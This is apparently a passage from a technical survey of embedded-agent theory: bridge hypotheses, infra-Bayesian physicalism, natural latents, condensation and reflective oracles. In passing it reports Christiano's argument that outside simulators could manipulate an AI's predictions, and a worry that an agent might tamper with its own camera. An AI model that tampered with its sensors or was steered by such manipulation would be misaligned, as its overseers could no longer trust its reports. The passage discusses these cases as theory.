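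An agent's own data may not determine where the physics ends and the bridge begins. Agent 1 would get the same readings if its sensor watched a coin and reported heads as "even". The agents could tell which is the case by comparing their readings. If both sensors watch the same die, "even" coincides with "high" and "odd" with "low" on two thirds of the rolls. If agent 1's sensor watches a separate coin, the readings match in this way only half the time.

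In *Bridge Collapse*, Bensinger (2014) argues that a Cartesian learner handles its own bridge badly. He uses a pair of tape machines like Hutter's, with Alice as the agent and Everett as the environment. Alice starts with four equally likely hypotheses: Everett always writes 0, always writes 1, copies her last symbol, or writes its opposite. She writes 1 and receives 1, which leaves "always 1" and "copies" with probability 1/2 each. All four hypotheses are about what Everett writes, and all assume that his symbol will arrive on Alice's input tape and that she will still be running the same program when it does. This assumption is her bridge, and no evidence can count against it.

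The fixed part of the bridge is small. If somebody replaced a robot's camera, Alice could learn about the change, because a hypothesis about Everett can include the camera. But like AIXI, she can't represent a change on her own side of the tape.

Bensinger contrasts her with Cai, a robot that lives in a world of coloured tiles and wants as many of them as possible to be grey. If Cai can consider the hypothesis that its perceptions depend on a particular tile in its left side, it can work out that damage to this tile would make its later choices worse and lead to fewer grey tiles. It will then protect the tile without being told to. A Cartesian Cai couldn't consider that a modification might make it smell its surroundings instead of seeing them.

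The opposite mistake is to treat everything as the same kind of thing. TALE-SPIN, a story-writing program from the 1970s, treated gravity as a character. When an ant fell into a river, the program inferred that gravity had pulled him in and so was in the water too. Because gravity couldn't swim and had no friends to rescue it, the program had it drown. Bensinger wants an agent that keeps its data separate from the physical world but has flexible hypotheses about how the two are connected.

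One commenter on the post objected that only AIXI's uncomputability prevents it from modelling itself, and that a computable agent could easily include itself in its model of the environment. This is true, but the agent would also need a bridge hypothesis identifying one of the machines in its model as the one doing the modelling. The same commenter observed that people start out as dualists and revise this view after learning what drugs and injuries do to the mind. This seems a good reason to think a learner can start with a poor bridge hypothesis, provided its hypotheses include better ones.

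Another commenter suggested that a Cartesian agent could care about real paperclips and not only about its own inputs. Bensinger agreed, but worried that such an agent might tamper with its camera, believing this would create paperclips. A third commenter asked whether the problem arises outside odd cases, such as somebody inserting data into a brain. It does arise in ordinary life, since anyone who takes a sleeping pill and decides not to drive is allowing for a change in their own thinking.

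### Hypotheses without privileged channels

Bridges are also a problem for learners that prefer simple hypotheses. In the AXRP interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, explains that a theory of quantum fields may be short, but the rule that connects the fields to a camera's pixels is enormously complicated. A Cartesian learner has to count this rule as part of its hypothesis.

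If somebody throws a towel over the camera, the learner might consider the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever every pixel is black. "Every pixel is black" is a very short description in terms of the learner's inputs, so the learner would consider this hypothesis only slightly less probable than ordinary physics, whereas a physicist would find it absurd for a law of nature to depend on one particular camera.

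Kosoy also describes an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Beings in another universe might simulate an AI's inputs and store them somewhere that is easy to describe. If this made the bridge 100 bits shorter, the AI would consider the simulation $2^{100}$ times as probable as the ordinary explanation. The simulators could then manipulate the AI's predictions until one proved false, and by then it might be too late. A person with the same evidence would have no reason to agree with the AI, so the two would disagree only because of their different positions in the world.

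Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, propose a theory in which hypotheses describe the world without starting from any agent's inputs. A hypothesis covers two sets:

- $\Phi$ contains the possible physical states or histories of the universe, which each hypothesis may describe in its own terms.
- $\Gamma$ contains the possible ways of assigning an output to every computer program.

An agent can be uncertain about $\Gamma$ because it can't run every program. A hypothesis can also link the two sets. For example, if a computer runs a program and displays the result, the number on the screen depends on the program's output.

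An infra-Bayesian agent may represent its uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of one, and it judges each option by the distribution in the set that is worst for that option. If the set contains every probability of "high" from 0.4 to 0.7, a bet that pays 1 for "high" is worth 0.4, and a bet that pays 1 for "low" is worth 0.3.

The *bridge transform* works out which programs the universe is running. Take a program whose output is unknown. Suppose first that the output is 0 and then that it is 1, and compare what the hypothesis implies about the physical world in each case. If the physical world would be the same, there is no reason to think that the universe is running the program. If the two cases have no possible physical states in common, the universe is certainly running it. If they overlap partly, the size of the overlap determines a probability. The transform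 thus turns a belief about $\Phi \times \Gamma$ into a belief about

$$\Phi \times 2^{\Gamma} \times \Gamma,$$

where $2^{\Gamma}$ is the set of all subsets of $\Gamma$. The extra term records what the physical world reveals about the outputs of programs.

An agent that knows its own source code can use this test to find itself. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent considers its program with "red room" as the input. It asks whether the world would be different if the program's output were "raise the left hand" instead of "raise the right hand". If so, the universe is running that program on that input, and the hypothesis predicts the red room. In the die example, a single hypothesis could describe the die, both sensors and both agents' programs. The agents could share this hypothesis, but each would find itself in a different place.

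Kosoy told AXRP that agents with different vantage points could have beliefs about the same thing, namely which programs are running and what they output. Aumann's agreement theorem states that two agents with the same prior can't knowingly disagree about the probability of an event. The usual theorem doesn't apply to two Cartesian agents, because each one's prior is about its own inputs. Kosoy hopes to prove a version for physicalist agents, but it is still a conjecture.

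### What physicalism costs

The most serious drawback is the *monotonicity principle*, which means that an agent's losses can never increase just because more programs are running. The agent can therefore want a program to run, but it can't count a program's running as bad, even if the program amounts to a person in agony.

This restriction follows from the bridge transform, which never makes an agent certain that a program isn't running. Any description of the world might be a coarse version of a finer one that includes the program. Since the agent judges its options by the worst case, an agent that wanted the program not to run would have to assume that it was running, no matter which option the agent chose. Kosoy called the principle the weirdest and most controversial part of the theory, and said that she and Appel don't understand it well. The restriction is a large gap in a theory of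 agents in general, because many of our strongest preferences are that certain things should not happen.

The agent's losses also depend only on programs and their outputs, so it is indifferent between a thing and a perfect simulation of it. Kosoy accepts this and suggests that it may even be liberating. A related consequence is that if two servers run the same program on the same inputs, there is no fact about how many copies of the agent exist. Kosoy argues that one could move the servers into the same room, then replace them with one computer that calculates everything twice to catch errors, and there would be no clear point at which two copies became one.

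An agent could learn nothing from its memories if somebody had written them into a simulation, so learning needs a further adjustment. According to the AXRP interview, when the agent compares policies, it takes responsibility only for choices that follow an unbroken sequence of earlier observations and actions. Kosoy and Appel had not proved any bounds on the agent's losses at the time of the interview, although Kosoy thought simple ones were feasible to prove. With a sufficiently broad prior, the best policy is as uncomputable as AIXI's.

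### A map learned from paired views

Two agents may be able to match their models without a theory of either agent's bridge. In *Social-JEPA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of image models separately on different views of the same things, then looked for a simple map from one model's internal states to the other's.

They used a design called JEPA, short for joint-embedding predictive architecture. An *encoder* turns an image into a list of 384 numbers, and a *predictor* uses the encoding of the visible parts of the image to predict the encoding of hidden parts. The two models in a pair shared no parameters during training. Afterwards, the researchers collected paired images of the same state, encoded each with its own model as $z_n^{(1)}$ and $z_n^{(2)}$, and chose the matrix $W$ that minimised

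$$\sum_n \big\| z_n^{(2)} - W z_n^{(1)} \big\|^2.$$

They then tested $W$ on pairs that they had not used to choose it. The main measure was $R^2$, the share of the variation in the second model's numbers that the map predicts. If we code the readings of the fair die as 0 and 1, $R^2$ is only 1/9, or about 0.11. The image models did much better:

| Dataset | The two views | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| smallNORB (toy objects) | Camera angles of 0° and 160° | 0.891 |
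| nuScenes (driving) | Front and rear cameras | 0.852 |
| nuScenes (driving) | Front and side cameras | 0.838 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | Two ways of altering the same photograph | 0.873 |

These results call for some caution. In a comparison with other training methods, Zhang and colleagues give a different ImageNet figure, 0.489, without explaining the discrepancy. The same comparison gives identical ImageNet results for two methods, DINO and iBOT, on all four measures. In the driving data, the researchers separated the pairs by timestamp, so frames from nearly the same moment could have been used both to choose the map and to test it.

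Shuffling all the pixels in the images lowered $R^2$ only from 0.891 to 0.616, so a fairly high value doesn't show that two models have both learned the shapes of objects. A measure of local structure fell much further. With normal images, on average about seven of an image's ten nearest neighbours in one model were also among its ten nearest in the other, compared with only one or two when the pixels were shuffled.

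Zhang and colleagues also used $W$ to transfer a classifier from one model to the other, where it was 51.70% accurate with translation and 49.59% accurate without it. Both figures would be close to guessing if there were only two classes, and even with many classes the translation added little. The map was more useful in training. A new model that was also trained to match an existing one reached 85% accuracy with 28% of the usual computation, but the two models were then no longer independent.

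The map relates the models' encodings of single moments, but the experiment didn't test whether it also relates their predictions. The researchers call this result an "isomorphism", which here means something weaker than a mapping that preserves the rules for how states change. They also had to supply the pairs, which required knowing which images showed the same state. When they deliberately mismatched 30% of the pairs, $R^2$ fell from 0.891 to 0.692.

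### What the shared objective contributes

Zhang and colleagues attribute the match largely to the training objective, which rewards both models for predicting the same underlying structure. They show that the objective leaves the choice of coordinates open. Suppose an encoder $f$ and a predictor $p$ make no errors. For any invertible matrix $A$, the pair

$$f_A(x) = A f(x), \qquad p_A(z) = A\,p(A^{-1}z)$$

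also makes no errors. Two perfect models can therefore differ by a linear map.

But this doesn't show that they must, as the researchers acknowledge. The same argument works if we replace $A$ with any reversible function, even a highly nonlinear one that a linear map might match poorly. An encoder that gives every image the same numbers also achieves perfect prediction, but its output contains no information about the images to translate. Guaranteeing a linear relation requires stronger conditions on the models and the data. In practice, the models' common architecture and training procedure probably help produce one.

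Models trained on other objectives also matched. Of those in the table, MAE learns by filling in hidden pixels, while SimCLR and MoCo v3 learn to recognise altered versions of the same picture.

| Training method | $R^2$ on smallNORB | $R^2$ on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| MAE | 0.882 | 0.409 |
| SimCLR | 0.678 | 0.437 |
| MoCo v3 | 0.987 | 0.358 |

The choice of objective matters, but JEPA's advantage on ImageNet disappears on smallNORB, where MoCo v3 does best. Both models in every pair had the same objective, so measuring how much sharing an objective contributes would require pairing a JEPA model with, say, an MAE model. Some pairs did differ in model size, and $R^2$ fell to 0.814 when one model was larger and to 0.742 when the difference was greater.

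All these models only receive images. Zhang and colleagues leave agents that move their own cameras and affect the scene for future work. As the die with a button shows, actions can change which distinctions an agent can make, so a map between two passive observers might no longer hold once they start to act.

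## Agents that predict the same data

Two agents can make the same predictions but explain them differently. Suppose two lamps flash together once a minute. Each flash is red or green, and bright or dim. The lamps always match in colour, which is red half the time. Each lamp is bright half the time, whatever the colour and whatever the other lamp does. Alice believes a hidden coin sets the colour of both lamps. Bob believes there is no coin and lamp 2 copies lamp 1's colour. Both give each of the eight possible combinations of colour and brightness a probability of 1/8, so no record of the lamps could favour one explanation over the other.

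Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, credit the philosopher W. V. O. Quine with popularising the problem that models can agree on everything testable and still have radically different internal structures. Zhang and colleagues measured how closely separately trained image models match, but their result covers only the models they tested. Wentworth and Lorell want a guarantee for models that nobody has examined. A *latent variable*, or latent, is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain the observed ones. For two agents, Alice and Bob, they ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's if she knows only that his explains the same data.

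### A concept that every explanation contains

The theorem makes three assumptions about Alice and Bob:

- They have the same probability distribution over some observable data.
- They divide the data into the same parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$.
- Each agent's latent accounts for the whole connection between the parts.

The last assumption, called *mediation*, means that the parts are independent once the latent $\Lambda$ is known:

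$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

Each lamp is one part of the data. Alice's coin mediates between the lamps because, once you know the colour, observing lamp 1 gives you no more information about lamp 2. Bob's latent is the whole state of lamp 1, its colour and brightness. This also mediates, because once you know that state, you have nothing left to learn from observing lamp 1.

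Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent also satisfies *redundancy*, which means that she could work it out from either part alone:

$$\Lambda^A = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

They call a latent that satisfies both conditions a *natural latent*. Alice's coin is one, because either lamp shows the colour.

Redundancy is enough to make Alice's latent a function of Bob's. Given any value of Bob's latent, the two parts are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent as well. But they are also always equal. If each were red with probability $p$ and green with probability $1-p$, they would differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, so $p$ must be 0 or 1. Each value of Bob's latent therefore allows only one value of Alice's.

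The other direction follows from Alice not knowing which latent Bob uses. He may use $X_1$ itself, as he does with the lamps, because $X_1$ always mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$. Alice's guarantee has to cover this case, so her latent must be a function of $X_1$. Bob may also use $X_2$, so her latent must be a function of $X_2$ too, and these two requirements together are exactly the redundancy condition.

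The proof needs the assumption that Alice's own latent mediates. Otherwise she could choose a constant, which is a function of anything Bob might use but explains nothing. The table compares possible latents for the lamps.

| Latent | Does it make the lamps independent? | Missing if you see only lamp 1 | Missing if you see only lamp 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colour | Yes | Nothing | Nothing |
| Everything about lamp 1 | Yes | Nothing | 1 bit |
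| Everything about both lamps | Yes | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| A constant | No | Nothing | Nothing |

Alice can compute the colour from any latent that mediates, but Bob is not guaranteed to be able to compute his own latent this way. If he learns only the value of Alice's coin, he knows the colour of lamp 1 but not its brightness, so he is missing one of the two bits in his latent. His model can therefore be translated into hers, but not the reverse. If both agents used natural latents, each latent would be a function of the other, so the two would be isomorphic.

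Translation can be possible even when it isn't guaranteed. Two agents who both happen to use lamp 1 as their latent can translate, but they couldn't have known this from the data alone.

The translation also works when the agents have seen different things. If Bob watches the lamps while Alice is out of the room and then tells her the value of his latent, she can still compute the colour, because the function applies to every possible flash.

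### How much an approximate match leaves out

Real data seldom satisfy either condition exactly. Let $H(Y \mid X)$ be the average uncertainty about $Y$, in bits, that remains once $X$ is known, and let $\text{Mut}$ again stand for shared information. For any latent $\Lambda^A$ of Alice's and any latent $\Lambda^B$ of Bob's,

$$H(\Lambda^A \mid \Lambda^B) \;\le\; \text{Mut}(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda^B) + H(\Lambda^A \mid X_1) + H(\Lambda^A \mid X_2).$$

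The first term on the right measures how far Bob's latent is from satisfying mediation, and the other two measure how far Alice's is from satisfying redundancy. If all three are small, Bob's latent almost determines Alice's.

The inequality follows from splitting the uncertainty about Alice's latent, given Bob's, into the part that remains after observing $X_1$ and the part that $X_1$ removes. The first part is at most $H(\Lambda^A \mid X_1)$. The second can't be large either, because $X_2$ nearly determines Alice's latent. $X_1$ therefore carries little information about her latent beyond its information about $X_2$, and Bob's latent already accounts for most of that information about $X_2$.

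Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the bound with a coin of unknown bias. Carol considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1000 times and notes the median, which is the face that came up more often, and then does the same with another 1000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch almost always has the same median. On average, somebody who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first.

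A rough calculation gives nearly the same number. The medians are likely to differ only if the bias is close to one half. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03 either way, so the median is uncertain for about 6% of the possible biases. For those biases the uncertainty is about one bit, which averages to 0.06 bits over all possible biases.

Wentworth and Lorell's general formula counts the larger redundancy error twice, so it shows that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. The version above gives 0.058 bits because the first batch determines its own median exactly.

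The median is much less informative than the bias, since learning only that heads came up more often leaves every bias from 1/2 to 1 possible. The median doesn't mediate between the batches, so it isn't a natural latent. But the bound requires only that Bob's latent mediate and Alice's be redundant, so anyone with a good explanation of the flips could tell Carol her median.

### Lamps that sometimes disagree

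Suppose now that the lamps have only one brightness and match in colour only 90% of the time. Each is still red half the time. For a latent to be exactly redundant, $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ would have to be equal on every flash. But all four combinations of colours occur. When the first lamp is red, the second is sometimes red and sometimes green, so $f_2$ must give the same value for both colours. The same argument applies to $f_1$. The latent is therefore constant, so it can't explain why the lamps usually match.

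So there is no exact natural latent here and no exact guarantee. Whatever latent Alice uses to explain the lamps, Bob could be using one that she can't compute hers from.

Alice might suppose that each lamp copies a hidden coin and gets it wrong with probability 0.053. The lamps then disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens 10% of the time. If Bob uses lamp 1 as his latent, his model leaves 0.30 bits of uncertainty about Alice's coin, out of an initial one bit. The bound allows up to 0.60 bits if Bob chooses a different latent. This is a poor translation, although both agents predict the lamps perfectly.

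With more data, the coin becomes a very good approximate natural latent. If each lamp is replaced with a bank of nine lamps, all copying the same coin with the same error rate, and the two banks are the parts of the data, then the majority colour in either bank is wrong only about four times in 100,000. Each bank therefore leaves less than a thousandth of a bit of uncertainty about the coin.

An exact natural latent exists if and only if the parts of the data are independent given something they are certain to have in common. Wentworth and Lorell expect the interesting cases to be approximate. For example, the temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an approximate natural latent, because any moderately large region gives nearly the same estimate of it and distant regions have almost nothing else in common.

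The parts may also be separated in time. If somebody shuffles a pack of cards for an hour, we can learn practically nothing about the starting order from the final order. But the colour of the cards' backs stays the same, so it is a natural latent between the first state of the pack and the last.

Wentworth and Lorell hope that natural latents will explain why people can share a language. A baby can learn a word from a handful of examples, so the baby must already have narrowed down the possible meanings. If words name natural latents, the speaker's and listener's concepts are guaranteed to match, though the listener still has to find out which word goes with which latent. Scientists could also test whether their own concepts are natural latents. If an old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and its concept is a natural latent over them, any later theory that explains how those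 parts are connected must contain that concept in some form.

The theorem supports the conditional claim, but not the claim that words do name natural latents. People might also share concepts because they have similar brains or learned from the same teachers.

### Concepts filed by what they help to explain

A natural latent is a single variable that covers every part of the data. Most models have many latents, each relevant to only some of the data. Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) describes a way to organise these latents that different agents will tend to share.

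In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) explains the theory with an information desk. The clerks have a fixed list of questions to answer and a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks one or more of these questions, a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible. For example, fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations. If the notebooks on each subject explained differential equations, a clerk would fetch the explanation twice for a visitor with questions about both. Putting it in a separate notebook, tagged with the questions on both subjects, avoids this.

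Ordinary data compression makes the complete file as short as possible, but a reader may have to unpack all of it to learn one fact. Condensation reduces how much a reader must read to answer each question, so it favours storing information about separate matters separately.

In the mathematical version, the questions are *given variables* $X_1, \dots, X_n$ and the notebooks are latents. The latent $Y_A$ has the set $A$ of given variables as its tags. The latents tagged with $X_i$ must together determine $X_i$. If a visitor asks about the variables in a set $S$, the cost is

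$$\text{cost}(S) = \sum_{A \,\cap\, S \,\neq\, \emptyset} H\big(Y_A \mid \text{all } Y_B \text{ with } B \supsetneq A\big).$$

Whenever the clerk fetches $Y_A$, the clerk also fetches every notebook that has all of $Y_A$'s tags and more, so $Y_A$ needs to contain only what those notebooks leave out. The cost is at least $H(X_S)$, the total uncertainty about the variables $X_S$, because the notebooks have to resolve all of it. In a *perfect condensation*, the cost equals this minimum for every $S$.

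*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools, and three words are then chosen independently. Each word is "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. This makes four bits, one for the topic and one for each choice of word. The table shows how many bits each of three ways of filing this information takes.

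| The visitor asks about | Minimum | Topic under all three words | Topic under words 2 and 3 | No shared notebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one word | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| All three words | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Filing the topic under all three words is a perfect condensation. If the topic is filed only under words 2 and 3, the notebook for word 1 needs its own copy, and a visitor who asks about words 1 and 2 has to read the topic twice. The amount a visitor has to read therefore depends on where a concept is filed as well as on what it is.

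*A summary of condensation* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) compares models of 36 points on a plane. The points fall into four clusters of roughly the same shape, and the clusters form two groups. One model predicts each point from all the earlier ones. Another turns a single block of random numbers into all 36 points at once. Both are efficient for somebody who wants every point but wasteful if they want only a few. A model with separate latents for the groups, the cluster centres and the common shape does much better on most questions. It still isn't perfect, because one point shows only roughly where its cluster's centre is.

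### What two good condensations have in common

Eisenstat's correspondence theorem says that two perfect condensations of the same given variables hold the same information in their latents. For any set $A$ of given variables, each condensation has a collection of latents whose tags include all of $A$, and each collection is a function of the other.

Individual notebooks need not match. In the original lamp example, Alice and Bob might both file the colour under both lamps. Under each lamp separately, Alice files its brightness, while Bob files whether it is "bright red or dim green" or "dim red or bright green". Both filing systems are perfect condensations. Alice learns nothing about lamp 1's brightness from Bob's note about it alone, because a lamp that is "bright red or dim green" is equally likely to be bright or dim. But if she also knows the colour, she can work out the brightness.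 The theorem therefore matches each notebook together with those above it.

Gillen and Chiang explain that a perfect condensation requires each variable, by itself, to determine every latent tagged with it. This is redundancy again, applied to each latent over its own tags. The latents must also satisfy certain independence conditions, so that they depend on one another only through latents with more tags.

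They then work out how to convert between the two theories. Anyone with a natural latent can build a condensation from it by filing the latent under every given variable and each given variable under itself. If the natural latent is approximate, its errors in mediation and redundancy both add to the cost.

Getting a natural latent from a condensation is harder. Suppose that in Kirchner's example another coin decides whether words 1 and 2 both begin with a capital letter, while word 3 never does. The three words then have no natural latent, because the topic alone doesn't explain why the first two words match in their capitals, and word 3 doesn't show the new coin's result. A condensation can still represent the data by assigning the topic to all three words and the capitals to the first two.

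Together, all the latents that have at least two tags form what Gillen and Chiang call a weak natural latent, which we can recover even if any one of the given variables is missing. For example, any two of the three words reveal both the topic and the capitals. To get an ordinary natural latent, we must choose a set of variables with no further shared structure inside it. Words 1 and 3 are such a set, and their natural latent is the topic.

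Gillen and Chiang show that the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of the one for condensations. A latent with every possible tag has no other latent above it, so the collections that the theorem compares contain only that latent, and two such latents must be functions of each other. The theorem for condensations applies to more models, but its conclusion about each latent is weaker.

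Demski also points out that information about a single given variable, such as the brightness of one lamp, has a place in a condensation but not in a natural latent. According to Demski, Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's theory is too objective, because it implies that there is one correct way to represent things, and would prefer a theory of what agents have in common. But Demski notes that the mathematics of condensation doesn't reflect this preference, since it too gives conditions under which there is a correct set of latents.

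### Data that won't condense

Some data have no perfect condensation. One example is two independent fair bits and a third bit that records whether they are equal. Any two of these bits are independent, so a latent with more than one tag can be a function of each of its variables only if it is constant. Each bit therefore needs its own notebook, and a visitor who asks about all three must read three bits, although the minimum is two because any two of the bits determine the third. Demski says that in general even an approximately perfect condensation may be impossible, because learning one variable can increase the information that two others share.

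The lamps that match 90% of the time don't condense either. The table shows how many bits each filing system costs above the minimum.

| Filing system | Lamp 1 only | Lamp 2 only | Both lamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each lamp's colour under that lamp | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Lamp 1's colour under both, and whether lamp 2 differs under lamp 2 | 0 | 0.47 | 0 |
| A hidden coin under both, and each lamp's error under that lamp | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.13 |

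None of these systems is best for every question. An agent that usually needs only one lamp at a time would choose the top row, and an agent that usually needs both would choose the middle row. The two agents could predict the same data equally well and still have good reason to use different concepts.

Eisenstat's theorem has a more general form for imperfect condensations. We take a slightly larger collection of latents from one model, to include information that has leaked into neighbouring notebooks, and the theorem bounds what is still missing. The bound is useful only if the models meet further conditions. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) is looking for conditions strong enough to give a close match but weak enough for interesting data to satisfy.

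One candidate is an *almost perfect condensation*. It has few latents, each latent can be recovered almost exactly from a large enough set of the variables tagged to it, and the latents nearly satisfy the independence conditions. For example, suppose there are many dice with unknown biases, and each observation is the sum of the rolls of two different dice. A single sum gives little information about either die, so the condensation isn't perfect. But if each die contributes to many sums, its bias can be inferred from a large batch of them. If the latents' tags also differ enough from one another, two almost perfect condensations should match latent for latent. Without this separation, a small set of latents in one model still determines each latent in the other. Eisenstat describes these results informally, without proofs. According to *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026),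 a low enough cost implies the conditions for recovery and independence, but the converse needs a stronger recovery condition.

Eisenstat uses a random walk to show why a one-to-one match may be too strict a requirement. A walker repeatedly moves one step left or right at random. Alice summarises the walk by recording the position halfway through, then the positions halfway through each half, and so on. Bob does the same but cuts the walk at different times. Both summaries satisfy the independence conditions exactly, yet none of Alice's positions needs to correspond to one of Bob's. She can only estimate each of his from a few of hers at nearby times. This seems a good translation, but a theory that recognised only one-to-one matches would miss it.

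### What "the same data" takes for granted

Alice and Bob must agree on the joint distribution of the parts of the data, not just on the probability of each part. They may still disagree about other data. Even when agents agree, the theorem may guarantee nothing about how they model each other. The two robots at the cart both forecast 0.28 for the reading "moved", but successive readings are independent, so the only natural latent between the readings is a constant.

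The error bounds allow for imperfect mediation and redundancy, but they assume identical predictions, and near-agreement about the data may not be enough. Suppose Alice is certain that two random strings of 1000 bits will be the same, while Bob thinks there is a 1% chance that they are unrelated. When the strings are the same, Bob's doubt lowers his predictive accuracy by only about 0.015 bits. Alice's natural latent is the string, but by Bob's probabilities, seeing one string leaves an average of about 10 bits of uncertainty about the other. This average exaggerates the problem, because Bob also expects the translation to be perfect 99% of the time. Still, a small difference in predictions can produce a large gap between latents if the unlikely cases contain a lot of information.

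The agents must also divide the data in the same way. Suppose Bob divides the original lamps' flashes into colour and brightness instead of lamp 1 and lamp 2. His two parts are independent, so a constant mediates between them and he doesn't need a latent for the colour. Alice can't compute her latent from that constant. The data don't determine which division is right.

The choice also matters when the agents agree on it. Wentworth and Lorell consider 1000 rolls of a biased die. Treating each roll as a separate part gives a poor natural latent, because a single roll gives very little information about the bias. Treating the first 500 rolls as one part and the last 500 as the other gives a good one. Condensation depends on a similar choice, and Demski warns that dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame. The given variables can be any questions the agents care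 about, including questions about things they can't observe directly. But the agents then need some shared concepts before they can use the theorem to show that they share others.

Kirchner ran into this problem when applying condensation to language models. Kirchner extracted features from the internal states of small models, assigned each one to the word positions it correlated with, and measured how many bits the features saved. The opening words of children's stories contained useful shared concepts, such as one that covered all of "once upon a time there was a". None of the methods found any in random passages from the web. Kirchner notes that ordinary text may still have shared concepts, but that they don't belong to fixed positions in a random passage. Dividing the text into phrases or clauses might have given a different result. Kirchner didn't test whether two representations that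 encode the data in few bits contain the same concepts, which is the subject of the correspondence theorem.

Both theories leave out how much computation an agent needs. Suppose both parts of the data display the same enormous number, which is the product of two primes. Alice's latent is the pair of primes and Bob's is the number itself. The two latents are isomorphic, but translating Bob's into Alice's means factoring the number, which no known method for ordinary computers can do in a reasonable time if the primes are large enough. Similarly, the clerks at Demski's information desk can do unlimited calculations. An agent with more computing power may also notice patterns that a weaker agent can't, in which case the two don't predict the same data.

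Demski also has doubts about the desk, because the theory depends heavily on visitors asking several questions at once and clerks fetching every notebook with a matching tag. If visitors asked only one question at a time and there were no penalty for storage, the clerks would do best to write a separate, compressed answer to each question, and shared concepts would have no use. Demski suggests also penalizing storage, which would give the clerks a reason to avoid duplicates even if visitors asked one question at a time.

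Finally, Alice and Bob only watch the lamps. Suppose somebody forces lamp 1 to be red. Alice thinks that a hidden coin sets the colours, so she expects lamp 2 to be red half the time. Bob thinks that lamp 2 copies lamp 1, so he expects it to be red every time. They predicted the same data, and the colour translates perfectly from his model to hers, but they disagree about what happens when someone interferes. To agree about an environment channel, they would have to agree on the results of every action. They could apply the theorem separately to each action, but it doesn't guarantee that a single translation will work for all of them. The theorem also doesn't cover data that depend on the agents' own predictions, as happens when each agent is part of what the other is trying to predict.

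## Agents that must predict one another

Agents that learn about each other are harder to predict than the lamps, because what each agent does depends on what it expects the other to do. The lamps flash the same way whatever Alice and Bob expect. Suppose robot 1 pushes the cart only when it expects robot 2 to push, and robot 2 follows the same rule. Neither can predict the other without working out what the other predicts about it.

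A Bayesian learner's predictions converge on the truth if the true environment is among its hypotheses and starts with a positive weight. The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called this condition a *grain of truth*. It is hard to meet when the environment contains a second learner, because the second learner's policy depends on its own hypotheses, some of which are about the first. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large set of hypotheses that includes the best policies of agents that use that same set.

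### Sets that leave out their own users

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small working example in which two players repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma. In a standard version, each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other earns nothing.

Each player believes that the other will cooperate until some round $t$, which may never come, or until its opponent defects, and will then defect forever. A player with these beliefs does best to cooperate until the other seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect forever. That policy is one that the other player considers possible, so both players have a grain of truth. They either cooperate forever or both defect from some round onwards.

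The example stops working if we add "tit for tat", the policy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, because the best policy against this larger set is no longer in the set. Adding the missing policy may not help. As Meulemans and colleagues explain, once player 2 considers player 1's new policy, player 2's best policy may change to one that player 1 hasn't considered. Adding that one may change player 1's best policy again.

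AIXI has the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a program could calculate AIXI's predictions exactly. Then a contrarian program could run it and always send whichever of two symbols AIXI gives the lower probability. The contrarian is a computable environment, so it is one of AIXI's hypotheses, and AIXI must eventually give each symbol a probability close to 1 before it arrives. But the contrarian never sends a symbol to which AIXI gives a probability above 1/2. So no program can calculate AIXI's predictions exactly.

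A program can approximate AIXI's predictions from below, which is all that AIXI requires of its hypotheses, but it can't do the same for AIXI's choices. If the estimates for two actions are 0.50 and 0.49, and both may still rise, the program can't determine which action AIXI will take. AIXI's hypotheses therefore don't include a second AIXI. Leike and colleagues remark that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment, and two agents can't each be more powerful than the other.

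### An oracle that may answer at random

Their solution gives every program access to an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer alone. A *reflective* oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. Each question names a program, an input and a number $p$, and asks whether the program outputs 1 on that input with probability greater than $p$. The oracle follows three rules:

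- If the probability is greater than $p$, it answers "yes".
- If the probability is less than $p$, it answers "no".
- If the probability is exactly $p$, it may give either answer, or choose at random.

The third rule covers programs that contradict the oracle's predictions about them. Consider a program that queries the oracle on whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if the answer is "no". If the oracle answers "yes" with probability $q$, the program outputs 1 with probability $1-q$. If $q$ were below 1/2, this probability would exceed 1/2, so the oracle would have to answer "yes" every time, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning rules out any $q$ above 1/2. With $q = 1/2$, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle may answer at random.

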